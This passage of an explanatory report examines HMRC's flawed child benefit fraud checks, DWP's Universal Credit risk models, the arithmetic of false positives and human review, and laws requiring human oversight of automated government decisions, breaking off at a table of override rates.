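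By HMRC's usual standards, the pilot was still a success. HMRC found fraud or error in 50% of its other child benefit enquiries and in about 40% of its earlier tax credit enquiries. The department estimated that the pilot had prevented around £15 million of wrong payments and that a full programme would save £14 for every £1 spent. The Treasury usually expects at least £3.

### The first rollout

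HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with people experienced in tax credit investigations. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff instead. In May 2025, a workshop of operations, policy and analytical staff decided that the PAYE check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process, after HMRC had suspended the benefit and requested evidence. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, later said in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that staff had wanted to streamline the operation and had wrongly judged that the change would make no material difference.

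HMRC also began sending a 14-page letter with 73 questions to everyone whose recorded journey was to the European Economic Area, including British families who had gone on holiday. It did this because it had learned in the pilot that it needed more information from some people who were still eligible after moving to Europe under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The Home Office searched five years of travel data instead of the previous 12 months. Nobody at HMRC had planned this, and nobody there noticed until the rollout was under way, because the share of claimants matched had stayed about the same. The longer period brought in old trips, and some letters concerned children who had not been born at the time of the supposed emigration.

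In the week beginning 20 October, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in the whole pilot. It told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making and that a member of staff had intervened in each suspension. But at the point of suspension, staff no longer had the payroll evidence that could have contradicted the travel data.

HMRC had no direct measure of how claimants were faring. It tracked complaints about all its child benefit checks, and these did not rise, but telephone calls rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October. By mid-October, MPs and journalists were also asking questions. At the end of the month HMRC stopped opening new cases. It trained the temporary staff to run a simplified PAYE check on families whose payments it had already suspended, and by mid-November this had restored 5,327 payments. It also let people confirm by telephone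 that they lived in Britain, without sending documents. HMRC apologised and backdated the payments of eligible families, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

An internal audit that December blamed the way HMRC had run the project. HMRC had not made a single senior official responsible for it, and no committee had to approve the move from pilot to rollout. Staff had made the decision about the PAYE check without formally assessing the risk. This was a failure of *institutional oversight*, or control over whether and how an agency uses a tool, as distinct from review of individual cases. A cross-government board had approved the data sharing based on the pilot, but HMRC regarded the changes as internal and did not tell the board about them. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes like these.

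Northern Ireland fared worst. By July 2026 HMRC had found that 744 of the 826 families it investigated there (90%) were eligible. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem. But The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* reports that the travel data were wrong in nearly 80% of the pilot's Northern Irish cases. If both numbers are roughly right, about 110 of the 140 families were false positives, a much higher rate than the 46% across the whole pilot. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the sample was big enough to reveal the problem if HMRC had broken the results down by region.

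### Why 63%, 71% and 59% were all reported

Over the following months, HMRC and ministers gave Parliament several counts of the families who turned out to be eligible. Each count was converted to a percentage of the same total, 23,794.

| Position at the end of | Eligible, as first reported | Share | Eligible, as HMRC later corrected it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 15% | 2,500 | 11% |
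| November 2025 | 14,994 | 63% | 10,800 | 45% |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 71% | 12,800 | 54% |

Tomlinson gave the November figure in a written answer, and Marks gave the December one to the Treasury Committee, rounding it down to 71%. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, described the same 17,048 as people whose payments had resumed. HMRC withdrew these counts in March 2026 because it had mistakenly included cases that staff had screened out before opening an enquiry, according to *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), Beyond the Vote's summary of Marks's letter to the committee. The auditors' 59% comes from the corrected records in April, when only 3% of cases were still undecided. It consists of 8,829 people whom HMRC confirmed as eligible and 5,327 whom the late PAYE check removed. Another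 9,010 (38%) were ineligible.

The timing of decisions caused a second misunderstanding. HMRC could clear a family after one telephone call, but if a family did not reply, it had to wait for deadlines to pass before finding them ineligible. By the end of December it had found only about 1,000 families ineligible, and press reports that just 4.3% had been claiming wrongly treated this unfinished count as final. By the end of February, HMRC had found 9,600 families ineligible.

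HMRC made the opposite mistake in mid-November, when it told the Cabinet Office that it still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports this figure from an internal document. It was close to the pilot's result, but by then HMRC had changed most of the procedure that produced that result. Marks's January prediction of between 30% and 50% was more accurate.

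The National Audit Office said in its press release that "over 8000" eligible claimants lost their payments without warning. This figure seems to leave out the 5,327 claimants whom the PAYE check cleared, whose payments HMRC had also suspended. Including them, the total is about 14,000.

### What the early check was worth

The share of matches that HMRC confirmed as ineligible fell from 54% in the pilot to 38% in the rollout. Most of the fall must have causes other than the missing PAYE check, because the auditors counted the people removed by that check in both stages, whenever it took place, and moving it later does not change who is eligible.

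HMRC's explanation is that it accepted people's word by telephone. The auditors agreed that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, some of the families HMRC cleared were living abroad. The simplified PAYE check was also more generous than the original. The five-year search may also have contributed, by picking up people with one missing return flight several years ago. HMRC changed all these things within a few months, so nobody can say how much each one mattered.

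The effect of moving the check is clearer from the share of investigated matches in which eligible people lost their payments, which was 34% in the pilot and 59% in the rollout. If HMRC had run its simplified check first, it would have spared those 5,327 people and wrongly suspended payments to 8,829, or 37% of the matches investigated, which is close to the pilot's rate. This is a rough estimate. Some people who telephoned before the late check reached them would also have passed it, which makes the estimate of people spared too low, but the simplified check was lenient, which makes it too high. The figures still suggest that an early check would have prevented somewhat more than a third of the wrongful suspensions.

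The others followed from HMRC's decision to suspend payments before asking any questions, as it had in the pilot. Its reasons were that most of the people suspended in the pilot had proved ineligible, and that losing the money would prompt the rest to get in touch. But paying all 9,300 or so ineligible families for another month would have cost only about £1.8 million, assuming each had two children and received the current rate of about £195 a month. HMRC puts its savings from the rollout at £60 million.

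That sum is the main argument for the checks. It is less than half of the £128 million that HMRC had expected in the first year, and it does not deduct the cost of correcting errors, but it is a large return from fewer than 24,000 enquiries. HMRC also points out that it contacts less than 2% of claimants this way, whereas the obvious alternative is to make all 6.9 million families confirm their circumstances regularly. The auditors accepted the case for matching the data. Gareth Davies, head of the National Audit Office, said HMRC "should not be discouraged from pursuing innovative ways to reduce fraud and error".

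### The redesign of March 2026

HMRC began a second rollout in March 2026, in which it contacts families before suspending payments instead of afterwards. They have a month to reply before a suspension, and a further month before HMRC decides. Staff check PAYE first, and exclude people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, children born after the supposed departure and families who are still eligible under international agreements. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the match. HMRC sends the 73 questions only to people whose first answers suggest that the withdrawal agreement may cover them. It started with 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how each one was handled.

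In a letter to the Treasury Committee dated 2 September, Marks (2026) gives the latest results. In the first rollout, HMRC had now found about 14,400 families eligible and 9,300 (39%) ineligible. In the second, it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650, finding almost half of those families ineligible. The final ineligible share may well be higher, since ineligible cases took longer to close in the first rollout. Even with the extra checks, the match still picks out roughly one eligible family for every ineligible one, but eligible families that answer within the month keep their payments. The letter does not give the number of eligible families that missed this deadline and had their payments suspended.

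Marks also expects the programme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC and the Home Office are considering whether to search further back in the travel records. This time they would exclude absences that predate the child benefit award, and take steps to avoid investigating the same family twice.

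## Why are so many flagged people innocent, and how much can review help?

Nearly half the matches that HMRC investigated in its pilot concerned eligible families. False positives on that scale are common when a tool searches a large population for something rare, and simple arithmetic explains why. It needs the base rate (*b*) and two facts about the tool. The *detection rate* (*s*) is the share of wrong claims that the tool flags, and the *false alarm rate* (*f*) is the share of correct claims that it flags by mistake. Then:

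*share of flags that are right = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)*

Suppose an agency uses a tool to check 1,000,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. The tool flags 90% of the 20,000 wrong claims, or 18,000. It also flags 5% of the 980,000 correct claims, or 49,000. Only about 27% of the 67,000 flagged claims are therefore wrong. The agency could truthfully call the tool 95% accurate, because it classifies 949,000 of the million claims correctly.

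The same tool would do much better where wrong claims are common. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, has a specialist team check a random sample of claims each year. The table applies the invented tool to each benefit, using the share of overpaid claims from DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026).

| Benefit | Claims overpaid | Flags that would be right |
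|---|---|---|
| State Pension | 2% | 27% |
| Personal Independence Payment (for disabled people) | 3% | 36% |
| Housing Benefit | 15% | 76% |
| Universal Credit | 21% | 83% |
| Pension Credit (for poorer pensioners) | 33% | 90% |

Even a correct flag does not always mean that the claimant was dishonest. In Universal Credit, a benefit for people out of work or on low incomes, DWP attributed about a fifth of the money overpaid to honest mistakes by claimants or errors by officials.

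### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer examines all 67,000 flags in the first example. She clears 60% of the false flags and mistakenly clears 20% of the accurate ones. That leaves 19,600 people whose claims were correct and 14,400 whose claims were wrong. She spares 29,400 innocent people, but 58% of those who suffer an adverse action are still innocent.

The reviewer doubles the odds that a flag is right. Before her review, there are 18 correct flags for every 49 false ones, or odds of 0.37. She keeps 80% of the correct flags and 40% of the false ones, which raises the odds to 0.73. A second reviewer who was equally good and had fresh evidence would double them again, leaving 11,520 correct flags and 7,840 false ones. But the two reviewers would also have dismissed 6,480 of the 18,000 detected wrong claims.

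The doubling depends on the reviewer having separate evidence, such as HMRC's payroll records. A reviewer who sees only the record that produced the flag may dismiss correct and false flags at the same rate, which leaves the odds unchanged.

Reviewers also introduce errors, and whether they remove more than they introduce depends on how good the tool already is. Let *e* be the share of a tool's outputs that are wrong and *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Let *w* be the share of right outputs that she spoils. After the review, the share of wrong outputs is *e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*. This is lower than *e* only if:

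*e × d > (1 − e) × w*

If a system decides 100,000 applications and gets 5% of them wrong, a reviewer who corrects half the wrong decisions fixes 2,500. If she also wrongly changes 3% of the 95,000 right ones, she creates 2,850 new errors, and the total rises from 5,000 to 5,350. To reduce the total, she has to wrongly change fewer than about 2.6% of the right decisions. If only 1% of the system's decisions are wrong and she still corrects half of them, that limit falls to about 0.5%.

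Someone who reviews only flags can reduce errors more easily, because so many flags are wrong. The reviewer in the first example wrongly overturns 20% of the correct flags, but she corrects 29,400 errors and adds only 3,600. The same 20% rate would be disastrous in the second example. An agency therefore cannot assume that a reviewer who improves a crude fraud detector will also improve an accurate eligibility system.

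The condition counts all errors equally, but wrongly stopping a payment may do more harm than wrongly continuing one. In that case, a reviewer can increase the number of errors and still reduce the harm if most of her own mistakes favour the claimant. An official who wants to show that review works must therefore know both *d* and *w*, and which kinds of error each involves. The official cannot work out either figure from the number of overrides.

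### Reviews of Universal Credit

DWP began Targeted Case Reviews in 2022 to find errors in existing Universal Credit claims. Agents go through a claim and ask the claimant for evidence. In 2026, the department started testing a machine learning model to help choose which claims to review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, a spokesperson said that a member of staff would always decide each selected case. The department is keeping some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system.

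Critics of the trial point out that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. This percentage comes from DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), which records errors in 243,600 of the 1,149,940 reviews completed by March 2025. It therefore reflects the older selection methods, which the Child Poverty Action Group's guide *DWP's Targeted Case Review* describes as automation and data matching. It is a baseline for judging the new model and does not measure how well that model works. The errors include underpayments, so some of the 243,600 claimants were owed money.

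A low base rate cannot explain the other 79%, because about 24% of all Universal Credit claims are overpaid or underpaid. At that rate, the invented tool would be right about most of the claims it flagged. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that the reviews found errors in 20% of claims in 2024–25, while DWP's random sample for that year found them in 24%. On those numbers, DWP would have found more wrong claims by reviewing the same number at random.

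The department told the auditors that the two exercises are hard to compare because the random sample counts errors of as little as 10p, whereas the reviews look for larger ones. This is reasonable, and the reviews do seem to find expensive mistakes. DWP credits them with £1,168 million of savings by March 2025, or about £1,000 for each review, though this includes an estimate of overpayments that would have continued. The quality of the checking may also differ, and agents who miss errors lower the success rate however well the department chose the claims. The rate fell from 32% to 20% in two years as the number of reviews grew from 24,180 a year to 923,630. The department may have run out of obviously suspicious claims, its thousands of new agents may have been less thorough, or both.

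A fair trial of the new model would mix the claims it selects with randomly chosen ones, and have the same agents check both by the same standard without knowing which were which. DWP has not said whether it is doing this. In October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation, how many referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates varied between groups. Lilian Greenwood, the minister responsible, gave none of the rates but replied that DWP does not use these models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Her answer does not rule out using a model to choose claims for review, as the trial does.

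### The earlier model

DWP has published more about an older model, which checks requests for advances, the loans that support new claimants until their first Universal Credit payment. Fraudsters exploited the system when the department let people apply online, and the National Audit Office counted about 100,000 suspected false claims in the first 18 months. The model scores each request and sends the riskiest to an official, who approves or refuses it.

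This review has two useful safeguards. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the model's fairness, explains that officials do not see the score and are not told that a model chose the case. They also receive some low-risk requests, so they cannot assume that every request they review is suspicious. DWP compared the two groups and calculated that flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as requests in a random sample.

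The assessment does not give the share of flagged requests that were fraudulent, but one can estimate an upper limit. DWP estimated fraud and error in advances at £0 to £60 million in 2024–25, out of £0.8 billion paid. If the share of requests is similar to the share of money, at most 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, and a tool 2.9 times better than chance would be right in at most about 22% of its flags. So a model can nearly triple an agency's chance of finding fraud even though most of the people it flags are innocent.

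The model's direct results were small. DWP told MPs in a letter that officials had refused about 7,000 flagged requests in three years, which saved less than £5 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP said its other controls had prevented much more fraud. It did not tell Trendall whether the model's savings had covered its cost.

The fairness assessment compares how often the model flagged different groups and how often officials then refused the request. In the table, a value of 2 means the group's rate was twice that of the comparison group.

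| Group | Compared with | Rate of being flagged | Rate of refusal once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model failed most clearly on people over 45, whom it flagged more often and was right about less often. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it expected and promised to retrain it. By contrast, the model was much less likely to flag people who reported an illness, although the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, has said that earlier DWP tools flagged disabled people disproportionately. The group may have meant other tools, and a reported illness is not the same as a disability in law.

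Nationality is harder to judge. Officials refused flagged requests from foreigners and UK nationals at almost the same rate, so a flag was about equally reliable for both, but the model flagged foreigners' requests more than twice as often. Suppose it flags 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals and officials refuse 20 of those 100. At the published ratios, it would flag 227 of every 10,000 requests from foreigners, and officials would refuse 44. They would approve the other 183 after a check, compared with 80 for UK nationals. An honest foreigner is therefore more than twice as likely to have to wait. Human review cannot remove this difference, because the review itself causes the wait.

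All these comparisons treat the official's decision as the truth. If an official wrongly refuses an honest request, the assessment counts the flag as correct. Hiding the scores makes it less likely that officials simply agree with the model, but it does not show how often they are wrong. DWP would need a second, independent check of a sample of officials' decisions to measure *d* and *w*.

DWP could test only age, one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

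### What a false flag costs

DWP's best argument for keeping the advances model is that its mistakes do little harm. When an official approved a flagged request, the median delay was one day, whereas DWP paid most unflagged requests on the day they were made. A day's delay matters to someone with no money for food, and the median leaves out anyone the official wrongly refused. Still, an agency can reasonably accept many false flags if each one leads to a check that the claimant barely notices.

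An agency can accept fewer false flags if it suspends payments before review. Suppose review takes four weeks in the example of a million claims. If the agency suspends payments immediately, all 49,000 people with false flags lose a month's income, and the reviewer can later restore it to only 29,400 of them. If she reviews the cases first, those 29,400 lose nothing. Waiting means paying 18,000 wrong claims for another month, but the agency can try to recover that money later, as DWP recovered £0.6 billion of Universal Credit overpayments in 2025–26, whereas back payment does not undo an eviction. For much the same reason, HMRC changed its child benefit checks so that review comes before suspension.

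A Targeted Case Review falls between these extremes, because the claimant does much of the work. According to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, the Administrative Fairness Lab found that claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, sometimes from years earlier, or risk losing their benefit. More than 900,000 of the reviews completed by March 2025 found no error. The Lab wants DWP to narrow its requests for documents, explain why it chose someone, and review nobody more than once a year. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) drew on interviews with 22 claimants and questioned whether the procedure could remain fair as it grew.

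Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes an extreme case. A 64-year-old woman in Bristol attempted suicide during a review that began in August 2024, and her doctor warned DWP that she was at risk. That review ended with an order to repay nearly £2,000, so she was not simply a false positive, although a complaints body later found that DWP had given her wrong advice about her service charges. DWP began another review within three months, despite its own rule that the gap should be at least six. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026, and opened another in November. The article mentions no suspension of her payments. DWP has now apologised again and told her that there will be no further reviews.

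In October 2026 DWP ordered banks for the first time to flag accounts whose holders may have too much in savings or may have spent too long abroad. Its *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* states that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing" and only leads to further enquiries. The effect on an honest claimant depends largely on whether officials begin those enquiries by checking the records they already hold or by demanding more documents.

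## What does the law ask of the human supervisor?

Most laws on automated decisions require a person to take part, but they rarely specify how many errors that person must find. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan collected 41 policies on the subject and sorted them by their central requirement. They included 23 enacted or proposed laws and eight pieces of official guidance. The other ten were court rulings, manuals and agency documents about two disputed kinds of American risk score, one for criminal justice and one for child protection.

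| What the policy does | Policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | The EU's data protection law |
| Stresses the supervisor's discretion to depart from the tool | 14 | A Wisconsin ruling on criminal sentences |
| Requires human input to be "meaningful" | 7 | Guidance from Britain's data protection regulator |

These counts don't measure how common each approach is worldwide. Green found the policies through searches, news stories and academic articles, and the ten documents about American risk scores make up most of the discretion group.

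### Decisions made by a machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. A benefits agency would normally rely on the last exception, and the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose that a law may authorise.

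An agency can also avoid the article by putting an official between the tool and the decision. Green objects that laws of this kind, read literally, are satisfied by any human involvement, however slight. HMRC, for example, denied that it had automated its child benefit suspensions, on the grounds that a member of staff had intervened in each one.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made the article harder to avoid in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her credit score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions. On that view, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA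 had made no decision that it had to explain.

The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies get round Article 22. It also held that the article is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it. It left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

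The ruling suggests that an official's signature does not always exempt a decision from Article 22, at least when the official nearly always follows a score supplied by someone else. The law is less clear when an agency calculates its own scores, because the court relied partly on the presence of three separate parties. The test also measures how heavily an official relies on a score, not how well she corrects its errors. An official who rejected a third of all flags at random would rely on the tool less without correcting its errors any better.

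The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. According to the digital rights campaign group EDRi (2026), the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The group later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The wider data law package containing the proposal was still going through the legislature in mid-2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

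Many countries have copied the GDPR's approach. Kenya and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but give the people affected certain protections. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey let someone ask for a human to intervene after a solely automated decision. He objects that many people will not know about this right or have the means to use it, and that the harm may be done before anyone looks at the case. Tina Pearson, who took HMRC's letter for a scam, would have had to realise that it was genuine before she could ask for a review.

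### Freedom to disagree

Policies in the discretion group allow a tool to influence a decision as long as an official is free to reject its advice. The 2021 version of Canada's directive on automated decisions, which Green examined, required a human to make the final decision wherever the likely impact was high. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS risk score, wrote that staff should override the computed risk "as appropriate".

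COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged his sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores if they used their discretion in each case, and required the scores to come with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence, reasoning that the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score.

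Green thinks this reasoning is circular. If a score may only support a sentence the judge would have imposed anyway, there is no reason to show it to the judge. But a score meant to improve sentences has to change some of them, and then the defendant needs some assurance that the changes are for the better. This criticism may be slightly unfair to the court, since judges often weigh several considerations without treating any one as decisive. Still, such a consideration makes a difference in close cases, and the court did not have to decide what should happen when a wrong score changes the outcome of one.

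The court also gave judges little guidance on using their discretion. It praised risk scores as reliable but warned that they might be inaccurate or biased. A judge who reads both statements still cannot tell whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

### What counts as "meaningful"

Regulators noticed early on that an official could satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by approving whatever the computer produced. In 2018 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European data protection regulators, wrote that oversight had to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Two years later, the UK Information Commissioner's Office wrote that a decision is not exempt from Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it". A 2020 Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" of important government decisions that involve face recognition.

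None of the seven policies in this group defines the word precisely. Green found three common elements in them:

- the supervisor must have the competence and authority to override the tool;
- she must understand how it works;
- she must consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the tool's output.

By the last of these, HMRC's first rollout looks weak, because staff suspended payments without seeing the payroll evidence.

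The British Parliament has since put the idea into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Act permits such decisions more widely than the GDPR does, subject to safeguards such as human intervention on request, but keeps tighter limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records.

The European and British regulators both warned that an organisation whose staff agree with a tool too often may in effect be automating its decisions. An auditor can count how often staff override the tool, but the count can mislead. If a tool gets 1% of 1,000 decisions wrong, a perfect supervisor overrides only ten of them and appears to approve decisions automatically. The invented fraud detector described earlier was wrong about 73% of its flags. A supervisor who rejected half of 1,000 such flags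 would look independent, yet she would have accepted at least 230 false ones. Green objects to counting overrides for a different reason. He argues that if officials trust a tool so little that they want staff to overrule it regularly, they should improve the tool or stop using it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more detailed than any of these. Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, which include tools for assessing eligibility for public benefits and several kinds used in policing and migration control. It places most of its duties on the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system. The agency that uses the system is the *deployer*.

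According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (paragraph 1). Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse (paragraph 2). The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both (paragraph 3).

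Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its supervisors to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

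The item on automation bias is unusual because it writes a known human weakness into the law. But it only requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of the bias, which may not be enough to overcome it. Green cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which found that automation bias persisted even after people were trained and told to verify the machine's output.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. No other part of the article makes an action depend on the result of the human check. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these fields could lead to an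 arrest or a deportation.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an agency that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. It is otherwise free to organise its own staff and resources. The article sets no minimum time for each case and no limit on the number of cases per supervisor, so an agency could appoint well-trained people and then give them too little time to make enquiries.

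Enforcement will be difficult too. An inspector can check that a system has a stop button, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily show whether supervisors notice errors. An inspector could plant cases with known errors among a supervisor's ordinary work and count how many she caught, but Article 14 does not state how many would be enough.

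None of these duties applies yet, as of December 2026. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law postponed them, to 2 December 2027 for the systems discussed here. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act.

Many existing tools will have longer to comply. The amendments, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempt systems already in use on the starting date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare agency that introduces a risk score in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applied. The amendments left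 the wording of Article 14 unchanged but weakened a related duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Laws that require a fact

All these rules are mainly about the person who reviews the decision, while the US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 focuses more on what the agency has established. Before an agency stops, cuts or refuses a federal benefit because of a computer match, it must independently verify the information, notify the person of its findings and allow time to contest them. If the match concerns money, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when.

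The case of the retired man whom the Social Security Administration wrongly recorded as dead shows the difference. A caseworker could satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions, at least on paper, by looking at the flag and approving it. Under a verification rule, she would have to find out whether he is dead, which she could do with a telephone call. He would also receive a notice while he still had his food stamps.

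A verification rule is also easier to audit, because the auditor only has to check whether the case file contains independent evidence. To decide whether a review was "meaningful", the auditor has to judge how much thought the reviewer gave it.

The second source used for verification has to be independent of the first. A caseworker who confirmed the man's death in Do Not Pay would probably be reading a copy of the same mistaken entry. The Act lets a board within the agency waive independent verification for some information about benefits that another agency has paid, if the board has high confidence in the data.

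The biggest limitation is that many tools produce nothing an official could verify. An official can check whether a death record is true, but a judge cannot check a score that puts a defendant's chance of arrest at 40%, because it concerns the future. Even if she corrects a wrong entry in the record behind the score, she cannot establish whether this defendant will be among the 40% who are arrested.

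The AI Act bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on the output" of a face search of recorded images. Courts could read this as a demand for other evidence, which would come close to requiring police to verify the match. They could also decide that an officer's agreement with the match is enough, and the rule would then be another version of Article 22 of the GDPR.

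### Green's two criticisms

Green's first criticism is that these policies assume people can tell which automated outputs are wrong. He reviewed research on how people use automated advice and concluded that they are poor at this, so their overrides often make decisions worse. He also thinks it is harder to judge the quality of a prediction than to make one. He cites a paradox of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which an organisation adopts a machine because it outperforms people at some task, then asks the same people to check its work.

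That argument is strongest for risk scores and weaker when the supervisor can get information the tool lacked, as HMRC's staff did in the pilot. Green also sets a high standard by asking whether people can provide *reliable* protection, since an unreliable check is still worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. He acknowledges one contrary field evaluation, from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many of a risk score's errors.

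His second criticism is that a human check makes a faulty tool look acceptable and moves the blame for its errors to junior staff. Officials can then praise the tool as better than people and, when someone questions it, point to the people who supervise it. Austria's employment service defended its scoring of job seekers this way, praising the algorithm's objectivity while calling it only a "second opinion".

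Green's example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false face recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The officers may well have deserved criticism, but the department's leaders, not the officers, had chosen to use a system that the chief himself had said was wrong 96% of the time.

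The evidence for this second criticism is mainly statements by officials, companies and judges. These statements show that they use human review to defend the tools, but not how many agencies would have rejected a tool if the law had not offered them this defence. *Loomis* is better evidence than most, because the court made judicial discretion a condition of using the score.

One reply to Green is that the law has other reasons for involving a person. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) agree that oversight is partly meant to correct errors and bias, but identify two further purposes. The first is accountability. A computer system has no legal personality and cannot compensate anybody, so someone has to answer for the decision. The second is empathy, which allows a decision to take account of individual circumstances. In their example, a teacher asks why a student keeps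 failing and learns that the student is looking after younger siblings. The marks are accurate, so she has no error to correct, but she can now extend a deadline.

A conversation of this kind can also uncover mistakes. The supervisor may be unable to see that a record is wrong, while the person it describes knows at once. If the supervisor explains the reason for a suspicion and listens to the answer, the claimant can point out many of the errors. This is one argument for the GDPR's rights to an explanation and to contest a decision, and it holds even if supervisors are bad at judging algorithms. Many people also find assessment by a machine alone dehumanising, and for them a hearing has some value even if the outcome stays the same.

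Green accepts much of this. He thinks official discretion is desirable in principle and does not want agencies to leave decisions to algorithms, but he objects to laws that treat the presence of a supervisor as proof that a tool is safe. Corrêa and colleagues also have doubts about the AI Act, which they think only partly serves the purposes they describe. They criticise how it divides duties between providers and deployers, and its lack of rules on how organisations should run oversight or how long it should last.

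Michigan insists that its eligibility specialists are responsible for every decision, which gives a family someone to complain to. But the specialists did not choose the tool, and it is fair to hold them responsible for its errors only if they have the time and information to find those errors. Green would therefore require agencies to justify a tool publicly, with evidence that the proposed supervision works, before using it.

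## How often do officials overrule a tool, and why do they accept its errors?

Few agencies publish the evidence that Green asks for, but some have disclosed their *override rate*, which is how often staff change a tool's results. The rates for Polish job centres, Spanish police and Catalan prisons are all low.

| Tool | What it assesses | Results that officials changed | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
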